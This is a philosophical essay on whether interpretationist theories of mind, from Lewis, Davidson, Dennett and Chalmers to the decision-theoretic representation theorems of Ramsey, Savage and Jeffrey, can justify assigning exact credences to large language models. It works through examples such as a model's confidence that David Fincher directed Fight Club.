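# Assigning exact degrees of belief to language models by interpreting their behaviour

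## What it means to give a language model a credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually given as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Philosophers and economists developed the notion for people, and researchers now apply it to large language models when they report how confident a model is in an answer. According to interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, such a report is true if it matches the best overall interpretation of the model, because a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of it assigns to it. It is an open question whether this account can justify an exact figure for a language model, such as 0.73, or only a looser description, such as "fairly confident".

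*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the proposition that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club* to illustrate the main ways of getting a number out of a model. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is and use the figure it gives. She can ask "Who directed Fight Club?" a hundred times and count how often the model answers "David Fincher". Or she can ask whether the statement is true or false and look up the probability that the model computes for the word "True". Suppose that for one model she gets 0.75, 0.95 and 0.88. At most one of these can be the model's exact credence, and it is not obvious what would make it so, since many procedures that have nothing to do with belief also yield a number between 0 and 1.

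### Credence, belief, chance and calibration

If we can say only that someone believes a claim, disbelieves it or suspends judgment, we can't say that she holds one belief more firmly than another, or that a belief has weakened. In the textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Titelbaum describes a physicist who believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes whenever she drives to work, but she would not bet it on fusion. Later she reads about new difficulties with reactor design and still believes that fusion is viable, but less firmly.

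Comparisons ("more confident of this than of that") capture differences in confidence, and numbers also give the size of the difference. Titelbaum argues for numbers with the example of a job applicant who must answer one university's offer before a better university decides. A friend at the better university tells her that she is the likelier of two finalists to get the job. Whether she should turn down the offer depends on how much likelier she is, since a 51–49 split may not be worth the risk. Some philosophers say that to believe something is to have a credence in it above some threshold, though the threshold may be vague or shift with context.

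An objective chance is a feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone thinks. Once a tossed coin has landed under a cup, the chance of heads is either 0 or 1, but someone who has not looked may reasonably have a credence of 0.5 in heads. Likewise, Fincher either directed *Fight Club* or he did not, and a credence of 0.75 describes a state of opinion about whether he did.

A model's estimates are calibrated as a group if, for example, 80% of the propositions that receive 0.8 are true. A single estimate, such as 0.75 for Fincher, cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. Calibration also does not require beliefs, since a printed table of the historical frequency of rain for each day of the year could be very well calibrated.

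### What a language model computes

A language model is a function from text to probabilities. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, and estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), a model might give the highest probability to "be" after "To be or not to". A neural network computes these probabilities. It turns each input token into a long list of numbers, revises the lists layer by layer using the surrounding tokens, and converts the last layer's output into probabilities that sum to 1. Researchers call the numbers in the intermediate layers activations, and can read and alter them.

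To produce text, a program draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. After "Who directed Fight Club?" the draw may give "David". The longer sequence goes back in, and the next draw may give "Fincher". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the two steps:

P(David Fincher | question) = P(David | question) × P(Fincher | question, David)

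If the first factor is 0.97 and the second is 0.98, their product is about 0.95. With the same sampling settings, the model will also give that answer in roughly 95% of runs over many repetitions. The same randomness affects any figure the model outputs for its own confidence, so it may output "75%" on one run and "80%" on the next.

The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that developers set by training. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token throughout a body of text, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. In post-training, developers adapt the network for conversation by training it on sample exchanges and on responses that people have ranked, to favour helpful, honest and harmless output.

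So the 0.88 for "True" is primarily the probability of a token. Pretraining pushes it towards how often such a word follows similar text, and post-training pushes it towards what human rankers preferred. Both may often favour true answers, but neither guarantees that 0.88 measures confidence about who directed a film.

Describing a model as only predicting tokens does not show that it cannot have opinions about films, though. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores post-training, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. People can describe a chess program as moving electrons around, but it still plays chess. Researchers have to study a trained network to find out what it has come to do.

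### Whether researchers mean it literally

Keeling and Street argue that, at least in general, researchers who say how confident a model is are attributing beliefs to it. If they weren't, the puzzle would go away. On Keeling and Street's view, someone who writes that a model is 75% confident is expressing a belief about the model's degree of confidence, and her statement is true or false depending on whether the model is that confident. They start by presuming this because such statements look like descriptions and researchers back them with measurements, which would be odd if the researchers thought there was nothing to measure. Keeling and Street then consider and reject the two most obvious alternatives.

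Keeling and Street conclude that "confidence" is not just shorthand for token probability when researchers apply it to language models. Researchers speak of a model's confidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, as well as its confidence that one token follows another, and whether Fincher directed the film doesn't depend on which word follows which prompt. This seems right, although some of the usage that Keeling and Street quote is looser than their conclusion. In 2022, for instance, Lampinen and colleagues wrote only that the probability of the top answers could be read as "a kind of confidence measure".

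Keeling and Street use researchers' stated aims to argue against treating the numbers as merely useful signals. On that view, a developer who wants to limit misinformation can train a model to attach calibrated estimates to its assertions, and readers can use them to decide how much weight to give each assertion, whether or not the model has any real confidence. But Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted eventually to train honest systems, which in their view must faithfully evaluate their own confidence. Lin and colleagues (2022) warned that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person, and they counted this as compatible with a kind of dishonesty. That warning makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own that its output could match or misrepresent.

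That is a good argument about the researchers it quotes, but its weak spot is that a researcher who hopes to build honest systems someday may still regard the figure she reports today as a rough proxy. The argument also relies on ruling out other readings, and newer work offers one it did not consider. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a degree of belief as a hidden number, inferred from a model's responses to some prompts about a case and then used to predict its responses to others. They write of models acting "as if" they held beliefs, and they grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything. This is one of the non-literal exceptions that Keeling and Street allow for. Literal talk of credences continues elsewhere. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) includes the remark that models seem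 unable to report "their credence" in a claim in line with the basic axioms of probability, which presupposes that there is a credence to report.

A statement that a model has a credence can be meant literally and still be false. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) call views "inflationist" if they hold that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are true, and "deflationist" if they are more sceptical. Keeling and Street take an intermediate position on credences. They think it plausible that models have them, but find the evidence inconclusive and doubt that current techniques would measure them reliably even if models do have them.

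### A mental state or a summary of choices

Suppose a woman will pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Mentalists about credence hold that her 0.75 confidence is a real psychological state which, together with her desires, causes her to pay. Behaviourists, the dominant school in microeconomics, treat the 0.75 as a formal construct. It summarises this choice and her others, provided they are consistent enough to be summarised this way, but it is not a state in her that causes them.

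Keeling and Street interpret claims about language models' credences in the mentalist way, for two reasons. The first is that behaviourists would look for consistent choices, whereas researchers cite reported confidence and the frequency of repeated answers. This described the field better in 2024 than it does now. Of the sixteen outputs that Smolin and Wilder collected for each case, thirteen were yes-or-no decisions, some of them bets at stated odds. Keeling and Street's second reason is less dated. Researchers say that a model's confidence gives insight into its processing, and a construct that causes nothing could not explain that processing.

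Interpretationism, which fits neither camp exactly, holds that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Smolin and Wilder quote a version from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The interpretationist is close to the behaviourist because she does not have to find a separate inner item before calling the attribution true. But she can count the belief as real, and she can use everything the system does as evidence, including what it outputs in conversation.

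Behaviour usually fits more than one interpretation. A model that outputs "Fincher directed Fight Club" might believe it and aim to inform, or it might believe that Sofia Coppola directed the film and aim to mislead. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter prefers, among the interpretations that fit, those that make the subject more rational or more often right. Here the principle favours the first interpretation unless other behaviour counts against it. The principle is central to the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) pairs it with his demand for coherence, that a subject's attitudes must fit together. Davidson meant logical coherence; for degrees of belief, the matching demand is that they obey the axioms of probability: no proposition gets less than 0, a certain truth gets 1, and when two propositions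 cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. A credence of 0.75 that Fincher directed the film thus requires a credence of 0.25 that he did not.

### What an exact number adds

An interpreter who claims that a model believes Fincher directed *Fight Club* has to rule out disbelief and suspended judgment, but one who claims that its credence is 0.75 has to rule out 0.74, 0.76 and every other value. Almost no ordinary behaviour distinguishes values this close. Suppose two people who care only about expected winnings are offered a ticket that pays a dollar if Fincher directed the film. If one has a credence of 0.75 and the other 0.76, they will disagree about buying it only when its price is between 75 and 76 cents. So the interpreter needs either evidence of very fine-grained choices or a reason, based on the principle of charity,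 to favour one number over its neighbours, but it is hard to see why 0.75 should look more reasonable than 0.76.

Smolin and Wilder's method shows where an exact scale can come from. For each yes-or-no decision they fit

logit P(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z)

where z is the hidden degree of belief, logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), and α and β are free to differ from one decision to the next, with β positive. One could stretch or shift logit(z) across all cases, adjust α and β to compensate, and fit these decisions exactly as well. What pins the scale down is a separate assumption, that the probability the model reports in words equals z on average. The decisions on their own therefore support an ordering of cases by confidence much better than they support any particular figure.

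Exact numbers may also imply things about a subject's state of mind that are not true. *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* describes someone who is more confident that the Democrats will lose an election than that they will win, and more confident that humans have warmed the climate than that they have not, but who has no view on whether she is more confident of a Democratic loss or of human-caused warming. Assigning her credences of 0.6 in the loss and 0.8 in the warming implies that she is more confident of the warming. There may also be no fact about how much more confident a subject is in one claim than in another, just as the Beatles, Titelbaum observes, were better than the Monkees but not by any numerical amount.

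He is less sympathetic to the objection that people "don't have numbers in their heads". Molecules do not carry numbers either, yet physicists can measure the temperature of a gas. Lacking internal numbers does not rule out exact credences, provided a person's attitudes have enough structure for numbers to represent them well. A language model does contain numbers, including the probability of "True", but having such a number is not enough to give it an exact credence, because its attitudes need that structure too.

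Where the structure doesn't determine a precise credence, which is one exact number, philosophers can use an imprecise credence. This is a state of belief represented by a set of probability functions, each of which assigns numbers to propositions in keeping with the axioms. If the functions in the set give Fincher anything from 0.7 to 0.9, the subject is more confident than not but has no exact degree of confidence within that range. A researcher's margin of error is different because the subject has an exact credence that the researcher knows only roughly. The 0.75, 0.88 and 0.95 from the *Fight Club* example could be poor measurements of one exact credence or a sign that the model doesn't have one.

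## Working out beliefs from behaviour: radical interpretation applied to language models

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. She knows how his body moves, what goes on in his brain, what surrounds him and how he would move if things were different. From these facts she must work out what Karl believes and desires, how strongly, and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts settle the facts about a mind, not how psychologists should study one. On his account, Karl has whatever beliefs the best solution attributes to him.

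In one way, language models are ideal subjects for radical interpretation. Researchers who have a model's weights can inspect every step of its computation and restart it from exactly the same state as often as they like, which they can't do with a human subject like Karl.

### Lewis's principles

The interpreter needs some assumptions about how attitudes relate to physical facts, and Lewis proposed six. Under one of these, the principle of charity, she represents Karl as believing what she would believe in his place, given his evidence, and as wanting what she would want. This assumes that they share a way of learning from experience and some basic values. For a language model, even "its place" is unclear, because its evidence might be the training text, the prompt or both.

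Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does. Lewis understood this in terms of decision theory. For each action open to Karl, the interpreter multiplies the value Karl places on each possible outcome by his credence that the action would lead to it, then adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. The action Karl performs should be the one with the highest expected utility.

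The remaining principles concern language. The principle of truthfulness is that Karl's words have meanings on which he generally tries to speak the truth and expects others to do the same. The principle of generativity is that the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules, so the interpreter can't choose a convenient meaning for each sentence separately. The manifestation principle is that Karl's beliefs, as he would put them in his own language, normally show in what he is disposed to say. The triangle principle is that his beliefs are the same whether the interpreter states them in his language or in hers.

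Lewis solved for the attitudes first, using charity and rationalization, and then for meanings. That order is awkward for a chatbot because almost all it does is produce text. Karl also eats, runs from danger and goes to work, so his interpreter can learn a good deal about him before she understands a word he says. With a chatbot, she could assume that its English words mean what they mean when people use them. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain intentions, which they think it cannot plausibly have. If they are right that meaning requires these intentions, then by assuming the words have their usual meanings, the interpreter also assumes some of the attitudes she was supposed to find out.

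Lewis doubted that two different solutions could satisfy all the principles perfectly. If someone produced such a pair, he would conclude that a principle was still missing. He offered this as a creed, without proof. It does little to support assigning an exact credence to a language model, because no interpretation of a current model fits perfectly, and several imperfect ones could be equally good.

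### Davidson and Dennett

Donald Davidson gave his interpreter much less information. She has only the speaker's behaviour and its surroundings, and starts from the sentences he holds true in various circumstances. If he holds "Es regnet" true mostly when it is raining nearby, he probably means that it is raining, and believes it. She has to work out meaning and belief together, because almost any account of what he means will fit his behaviour if she credits him with strange enough beliefs, and vice versa. Starting from sentences held true suits a chatbot better than Lewis's order does, since a user can ask it which sentences are true. Davidson also drew conclusions about thought from the constraints on this interpreter. Besides his demand for coherence, *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* picks out the claim that only creatures in communication with others can think. Chatbots exchange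 sentences with people, but Davidson had in mind speakers who respond to the same objects around them, which a system that receives only text does not do.

In Daniel Dennett's version, we predict a system's behaviour by taking the intentional stance towards it. We treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In "Real Patterns" (1991) he argued that beliefs are real in the same way as a pattern in noisy data, which allows a description shorter than a full list of the data, even if the description has some errors.

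Suppose we try to work out a model's exact credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* from whether it accepts or refuses each of 1,000 bets. Recording each decision separately takes 1,000 bits. The rule "accept below 75 cents on the dollar", with 20 exceptions, takes roughly 200 bits plus the rule itself, since each exception takes about 10 bits to identify. This description is shorter, so the pattern is real. But a rule with 76 cents and 20 different exceptions would describe the decisions just as well, and on Dennett's view there need be no deeper fact about which rule is right. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of interpretation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the idea from W. V. O. Quine through Davidson to Lewis and Dennett.

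### New names for old revolutionaries

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism directly to language models. They say that beliefs, desires and intentions explain a system's behaviour well when they yield accurate predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. The hypothesis that an apple wants to reach the ground fails because nobody can specify independently when the apple wants this. Attributing a desire for coffee to a person does better, since it predicts that she will stop after several cups and probably want more tomorrow.

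Some interpretationists think that attributing beliefs to language models helps us predict what they will do. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may go on to output that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. The weights and the training data completely explain these outputs, but no one could use them to predict the outputs in practice. It is much easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. This can work even when the model invents details, since a model that makes up a post at Harvard for Lu will probably also give Lu an office in Cambridge. If a model contradicted itself about everything, though, interpretationists would have to conclude that it had no beliefs.

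Lederman and Mahowald also argue against the view that a language model only transmits human knowledge, as a library or a printing press does. On that view, its words have meaning because people once used them meaningfully, just as a photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet. New names are a problem for this view. When Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure and invent a name for him, it described "Marion Starlight", a pamphleteer who opposed the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is recognisably Robespierre, but if the task succeeded, no one in the training data had called him that. A standard theory holds that anyone who introduces a name must intend to refer to someone with it, so the case would be easy to explain if the model had intentions.

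The relevant intention might instead be a human's. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the user's intentions can't be essential, since the name would seem to refer even if a random process had generated the prompt. The reader's intentions are not enough. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, a listener could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would not mean rain. They also reject the designers' intentions, because two teams could build the same model for different purposes and its text would seem equally meaningful. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* instead appeals to the designers' intentions to explain how a model's names can refer. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk with chatbots as make-believe, which would make the novel name part of a game. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that "Marion Starlight" means anything.

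The argument therefore provides some evidence of attitudes, as Lederman and Mahowald claim, but only for someone who already thinks the new name refers. It provides very little evidence about degrees of belief, because a model could intend to refer to Robespierre whether its credence that he opposed the monarchy was 0.8 or 0.99.

### What a model does and what it wants

Most theories of belief require both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider these requirements separately in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They are confident that language models have internal representations. One of their main examples is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, with no description of the board. A probe, a separate classifier that takes the model's activations as input, could predict whether each square was black,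 white or blank with an error rate of only 1.7%. But an interpretationist needs goal-directed behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for that inconclusive.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think a being that acts only through text could have beliefs, since people also do much through text. Some models also control robot arms, and coding agents edit files, run tests and revise their plans over many steps. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a simulated character, run by a language model, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character then acted in ways that tended to bring about the party, and an interpretationist can explain this by its desire for the party and its beliefs about how to arrange one.

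An interpreter cannot learn what a system believes from what it does unless she knows what it wants. Suppose a user obviously hopes that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the model answers yes. Let *p* be its credence that he did, *a* the value it places on answering truly and *b* the value it places on agreeing with the user. If it maximises expected utility, it answers yes when

p·a + b > (1 − p)·a, that is, when p > 1/2 − b/(2a).

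If the model doesn't care about agreeing with the user (*b* = 0), its yes shows a credence *p* above 0.5. If *b* is 0.4 times *a*, the same yes shows only a credence above 0.3, and if *b* is greater than *a*, it shows nothing. The interpreter could estimate *b* by varying the answer the user hopes for, but she can't infer *b* from the change in the model's answers without assuming something about *p*.

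The same problem arises with a result from economic games that Goldstein and Levinstein use as evidence of strategic behaviour. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT running GPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played as responder. It may have become more confident that responders refuse low offers, which would be a change in credence, but it may equally have come to care more about the responder's share.

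In agent tasks the user often states the goal, which helps with interpretation. Suppose a coding agent wants only to deliver working code using few resources. Let *c* be the disutility of running the tests and *L* the disutility of delivering broken code. If the tests would catch any fault in time to repair it with no further disutility, the agent should run them when (1 − p)·L > c, where *p* is its credence that the code already works. When *c* is a tenth of *L*, skipping the tests shows a credence of at least 0.9. But the exact figure depends on the ratio of *c* to *L*, which the user has not stated.

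The agent may also have goals other than the user's. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that pretraining, later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request all influence what an agent does, without any clear hierarchy. They also worry that desires which come from a prompt are parasitic on it. That matters less here, because an agent's behaviour can still reveal its credences if it steadily pursues a goal taken from the prompt. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman discuss desires in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*. Under the definition that Smolin and Wilder quote from them, desires have to be tested along with beliefs, so anyone who assumes that a chatbot wants to be honest has skipped part of the test.

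### Whose credence it is

So far "the model" has meant whatever has the beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as perhaps the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to language models at all, because slightly rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. One response they consider is that every session produces a new agent with its own beliefs and desires.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the interlocutor is a thread, a series of steps in which each one receives the conversation so far from the step before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, recounts how Chalmers rules out the alternatives. He rejects the weights because they compute nothing until hardware runs them. He rejects a particular machine because one conversation can move between machines and one machine can serve many conversations.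 A virtual copy of the model, run on several machines, also fails if the provider can switch models in the middle of a conversation without seeming to replace the interlocutor. A thread can be real even though no single machine contains it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* gives Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on hardware around the world and still holds the customer's items.

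The credence an interpreter assigns depends on whether she treats the conversation or the weights as the subject. Suppose a model bets on Fincher as if its credence were 0.95, until a user pastes in an article that credits someone else, and then bets as if it were 0.4. If the subject is the conversation, the two credences don't conflict, because they belong to different subjects with different evidence. If the subject is the weights, the interpreter could average the two, but then the answer would depend on how many users happened to paste in the article. It seems more natural to say that the weights have no credence about Fincher, only a disposition to produce conversations that have one.

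In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as playing a range of possible characters at once, all consistent with the conversation so far. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions has an object in mind from the start. If a user regenerates a chatbot's final answer, the chatbot may name a different object each time, always one that fits its earlier replies. So it need not have settled on an object before naming one.

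Something similar could happen with credences. If 80% of a model's replies came from a well-informed character with a credence of 0.99 in Fincher, and 20% from a confused one with a credence of 0.4, the average would be 0.87, which neither character has. There may be no actor behind them who has it either, since on Shanahan's account the system that plays the characters need not have opinions of its own.

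Goldstein and Levinstein's other response to instability is that the model may be a single stable agent that wants to please the user and sometimes says what it does not believe. Its bets after the pasted article may then show only that it is going along with the user, and its credence might have been 0.95 throughout. An interpreter can't rule this out without settling what the model wants. One commenter on pauldfr's Substack blames the talk of personas on a misguided search for a single set of beliefs and desires belonging to the overall model, and prefers to assign them roughly conversation by conversation.

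A short conversation contains little behaviour from which to derive an exact credence. Researchers can get round this by copying the conversation at one point and offering each copy a different bet. The copies share a past, and none contains the others' bets, so their responses together show what the original was disposed to do. Lewis's interpreter also knew what Karl would do in other circumstances, but only because Lewis stipulated it. Other conversations may also be relevant. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had stated his problem too individualistically, as though Karl were the only one of his kind. The same weights are used in a great many conversations, and the interpreter needs some reason to count or not count these as others of the same kind.

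### Quasi-belief

Chalmers sets aside the dispute about whether any of these subjects really believes anything by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that Fincher directed the film if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes he did. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for quasi-belief. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness can therefore accept that chatbots have quasi-beliefs and still deny that they have beliefs.

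Congdon objects that a prompt can instantly reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, for instance by telling it to play a villain, and that something so easily reversed is more a prediction tied to its context than a state of mind. Chalmers answers worries about instability by saying that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for interpretation, even if a system is too inconsistent in some areas to have quasi-beliefs there. That seems fair for the belief that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, since a model rarely changes its answers about this unless a prompt pushes it to change them. It is less reassuring about degrees of belief, because a model could consistently favour Fincher while its betting odds varied a good deal.

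One could speak of quasi-credences in the same spirit. We could then set aside the question of whether models have real credences, but the numbers would be no more exact. If a model's behaviour fits credences of 0.75 and 0.76 equally well, it also fits quasi-credences of 0.75 and 0.76 equally well. Chalmers also leaves open which scheme of interpretation is appropriate, and two schemes could give different numbers for the same behaviour.

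### Thermostats and lookup tables

Chalmers accepts that even simple systems have quasi-beliefs, such as a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment. This is more awkward for interpretationists, who are talking about belief itself and seem committed to saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold. Lederman and Mahowald's criteria give them a partial answer, because a description of the thermostat's switch predicts nearly everything that attributing a belief to it would, and just as easily. Dennett, however, accepted that thermostats have beliefs of a very limited kind.

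Even if he is right, exact credences are harder to justify. A thermostat that only turns the heating on or off gives an interpreter no reason to distinguish a credence of 0.73 from one of 0.9. An interpreter can justify assigning exact credences only if the system's behaviour varies with its confidence across many different choices.

Ned Block's objection, from "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), is harder to answer. He imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn it looks up the conversation so far and outputs the next line. It talks as well as a person, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking. Lederman and Mahowald say that ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, is better explained as a lookup table because this predicts its mistakes. That works for ELIZA, but Block's machine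 doesn't make those mistakes, and its table would be far too large to predict with. By their criteria, then, the hypothesis that the machine has beliefs looks like a good explanation. An interpretationist must either accept that it has beliefs or add a condition about how a believer works inside.

No one could build Block's machine, however. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Even if only one text in 10^300 made sense, the table would need far more entries than there are atoms. A language model has vastly fewer weights than that table would have entries, so it can't work by storing every conversation. The Othello experiment also counts against mere lookup. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the researchers left out of the training data all games that began with one of the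 four possible opening moves, and the model played those games equally well. Block's case therefore threatens interpretationism as a general theory of belief, but it gives little reason to think the theory is wrong about language models.

### What a credence explains

Keeling and Street object that credences that merely summarise a model's choices can't explain its processing. The same objection may seem to apply to the interpretationist's credences, because she also derives them from behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald would reply that an explanation can be good without describing mechanisms. Neuroscience hasn't made it wrong to explain a trip to the café by a desire for coffee, and they don't expect better knowledge of a network's workings to make appeals to its beliefs redundant.

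This is a good defence of credences as explanations of behaviour. If a model searches the web before answering one question but answers another directly, its lower confidence in the first answer may explain the difference. A researcher might also predict from that lower confidence that the model would refuse a bet at long odds, but could not learn from it which computation led to the search. Thought logging, the proposed practice of recording a model's attitudes from its internal states as they change, would require a link between credences and mechanisms, which interpreting behaviour does not provide.

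The defence also makes an exact number harder to justify. If assigning a credence is justified by what it predicts, then a figure of 0.75 derived from a model's bets must also correctly predict the model's web searches and its decisions about testing code.

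## When preferences fix exact probabilities

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey described how to derive exact credences from choices. In a simplified version of his method, a woman cares only about winning a certain prize. Let winning have utility 1 and not winning utility 0. She can take a ticket that wins the prize if David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, or enter a lottery that gives her a 0.7 chance of winning it. If *c* is her credence that Fincher directed the film, the ticket's expected utility is

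c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c

and the lottery's is 0.7. If she is indifferent between them, *c* must be 0.7.

An interpreter can look for the point of indifference by varying the lottery. If the woman prefers the ticket to a 0.5 chance but prefers a 0.75 chance to the ticket, her credence lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Each well-chosen offer halves the remaining interval, so seven offers narrow it to less than 0.01. This is the interpretationist's best route to exact numbers, because it relies on the subject's choices rather than her reports of her own confidence.

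The example depended on already knowing the woman's utilities and on assuming that her confidence of winning the lottery matched the real chance. Ramsey's own method requires neither. Suppose she prefers a holiday to a bicycle, and doesn't care how a particular coin lands apart from what she wins. If she is indifferent between "holiday if heads, bicycle if tails" and "bicycle if heads, holiday if tails", her credence in heads must be 0.5, since otherwise she would prefer the gamble that gave her the holiday on the likelier side. Anything she values as much as this gamble is halfway in utility between the holiday and the bicycle. By repeating this step, Ramsey could build a scale of utilities and then use it to measure her credences in other propositions.

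### Savage's theorem

Ramsey only sketched the mathematics. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a full proof in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, a state is a complete way the world might be, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. The subject ranks all possible acts. Savage proved that if her ranking obeys his axioms, there is exactly one probability function *P* for which she prefers act *f* to act *g* just when

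Σ P(s)·u(f(s)) > Σ P(s)·u(g(s)),

where the sums run over the states *s* and *u* is her utility function. Her preferences also fix *u*, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. This is a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she were maximising expected utility.

Savage required an agent's ranking of acts to be complete and transitive, so that she can compare any two acts and never prefers *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*. Under his sure-thing principle, her preference between two acts depends only on the states in which their consequences differ. She must rank consequences the same way whichever state obtains, and which of two events she would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. She must prefer at least one consequence to another. Finally, a continuity axiom requires that if she prefers *f* to *g*, she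 can divide the states into finitely many events so improbable that changing the consequence of either act on any one of them would not reverse her preference.

The continuity axiom makes the probabilities exact. It guarantees that there are events as fine-grained as the sequences of heads and tails in a long run of coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences. Suppose the woman would rather bet on Fincher than on a set of 747 of these sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 748 than on Fincher. Her credence is then between 0.729 and 0.731. Longer runs narrow the interval further, and only one number lies in all the intervals. But this takes infinitely many preferences. Any finite list of strict preferences that fits a credence of 0.73 also fits some slightly higher and slightly lower credences. A single case of exact indifference would fix her credence exactly, but someone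 who must choose one option or the other never shows it.

The economist Isaiah Andrews, in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), notes that some axioms, such as the continuity conditions, have no content for a finite set of options. He therefore recommends testing language models with a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that applies to finite data. The subject repeatedly spends a budget, at different prices, on tickets that each pay a dollar if a particular state occurs. Echenique and Saito found a condition that the subject's purchases satisfy exactly when some probability function and concave utility function together explain them all. (A utility function is concave if each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.) Andrews writes that nobody appears to have run such a test on a language model.

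If a model passed, its choices would usually fit more than one set of credences. Suppose a model has five dollars. Tickets that pay if Fincher directed *Fight Club* cost 50 cents, as do tickets that pay if he did not, and the model buys six of the first kind and four of the second. If its utility for money is logarithmic, its credence in Fincher is 0.60. If its utility is the square root of the money, its credence is 0.55, and if it is more averse to risk, with a utility of −1/x for x dollars, its credence is 0.69. Unless we assume a particular utility function, we can infer only that the credence is at least 0.5. If the model still bought more Fincher tickets when they cost 70 cents and the others cost 30, its credence would have to be at least 0.7. Testing more prices narrows the range of possible credences but doesn't reduce it to a single value.

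### Jeffrey and Bolker

Savage's theory requires the subject to rank some very odd acts, such as one that leads to a dry picnic in a state where it pours, because every consequence must be available in every state. Richard Jeffrey avoided this in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by having the subject rank propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. Jeffrey's theory requires fewer strange preferences than Savage's, but those preferences generally do not determine a unique probability function.

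To see why, set the desirability of a trivial truth at 0. Suppose one representation gives "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" a probability of 0.7 and a desirability of 0.3, and gives its negation a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of −0.7. For every proposition *X*, define

P\*(X) = P(X)·(1 + V(X)/2) and V\*(X) = V(X)/(1 + V(X)/2),

where *V* is desirability. If every desirability is above −2, the new functions rank all propositions in the same order as the old ones, and *P*\* obeys the axioms of probability. But it gives Fincher 0.7 × 1.15, or 0.805. Even the order of the probabilities can change, because if two propositions start out equally probable, the more desirable one ends up more probable. The ranking forces a single probability function only if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit.

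James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), made the probabilities unique again by supplementing the subject's preferences with her comparisons of confidence, such as being more confident of rain than of snow. That works, but the interpreter then needs some way other than her preferences to discover these comparisons.

### From the theorem to belief

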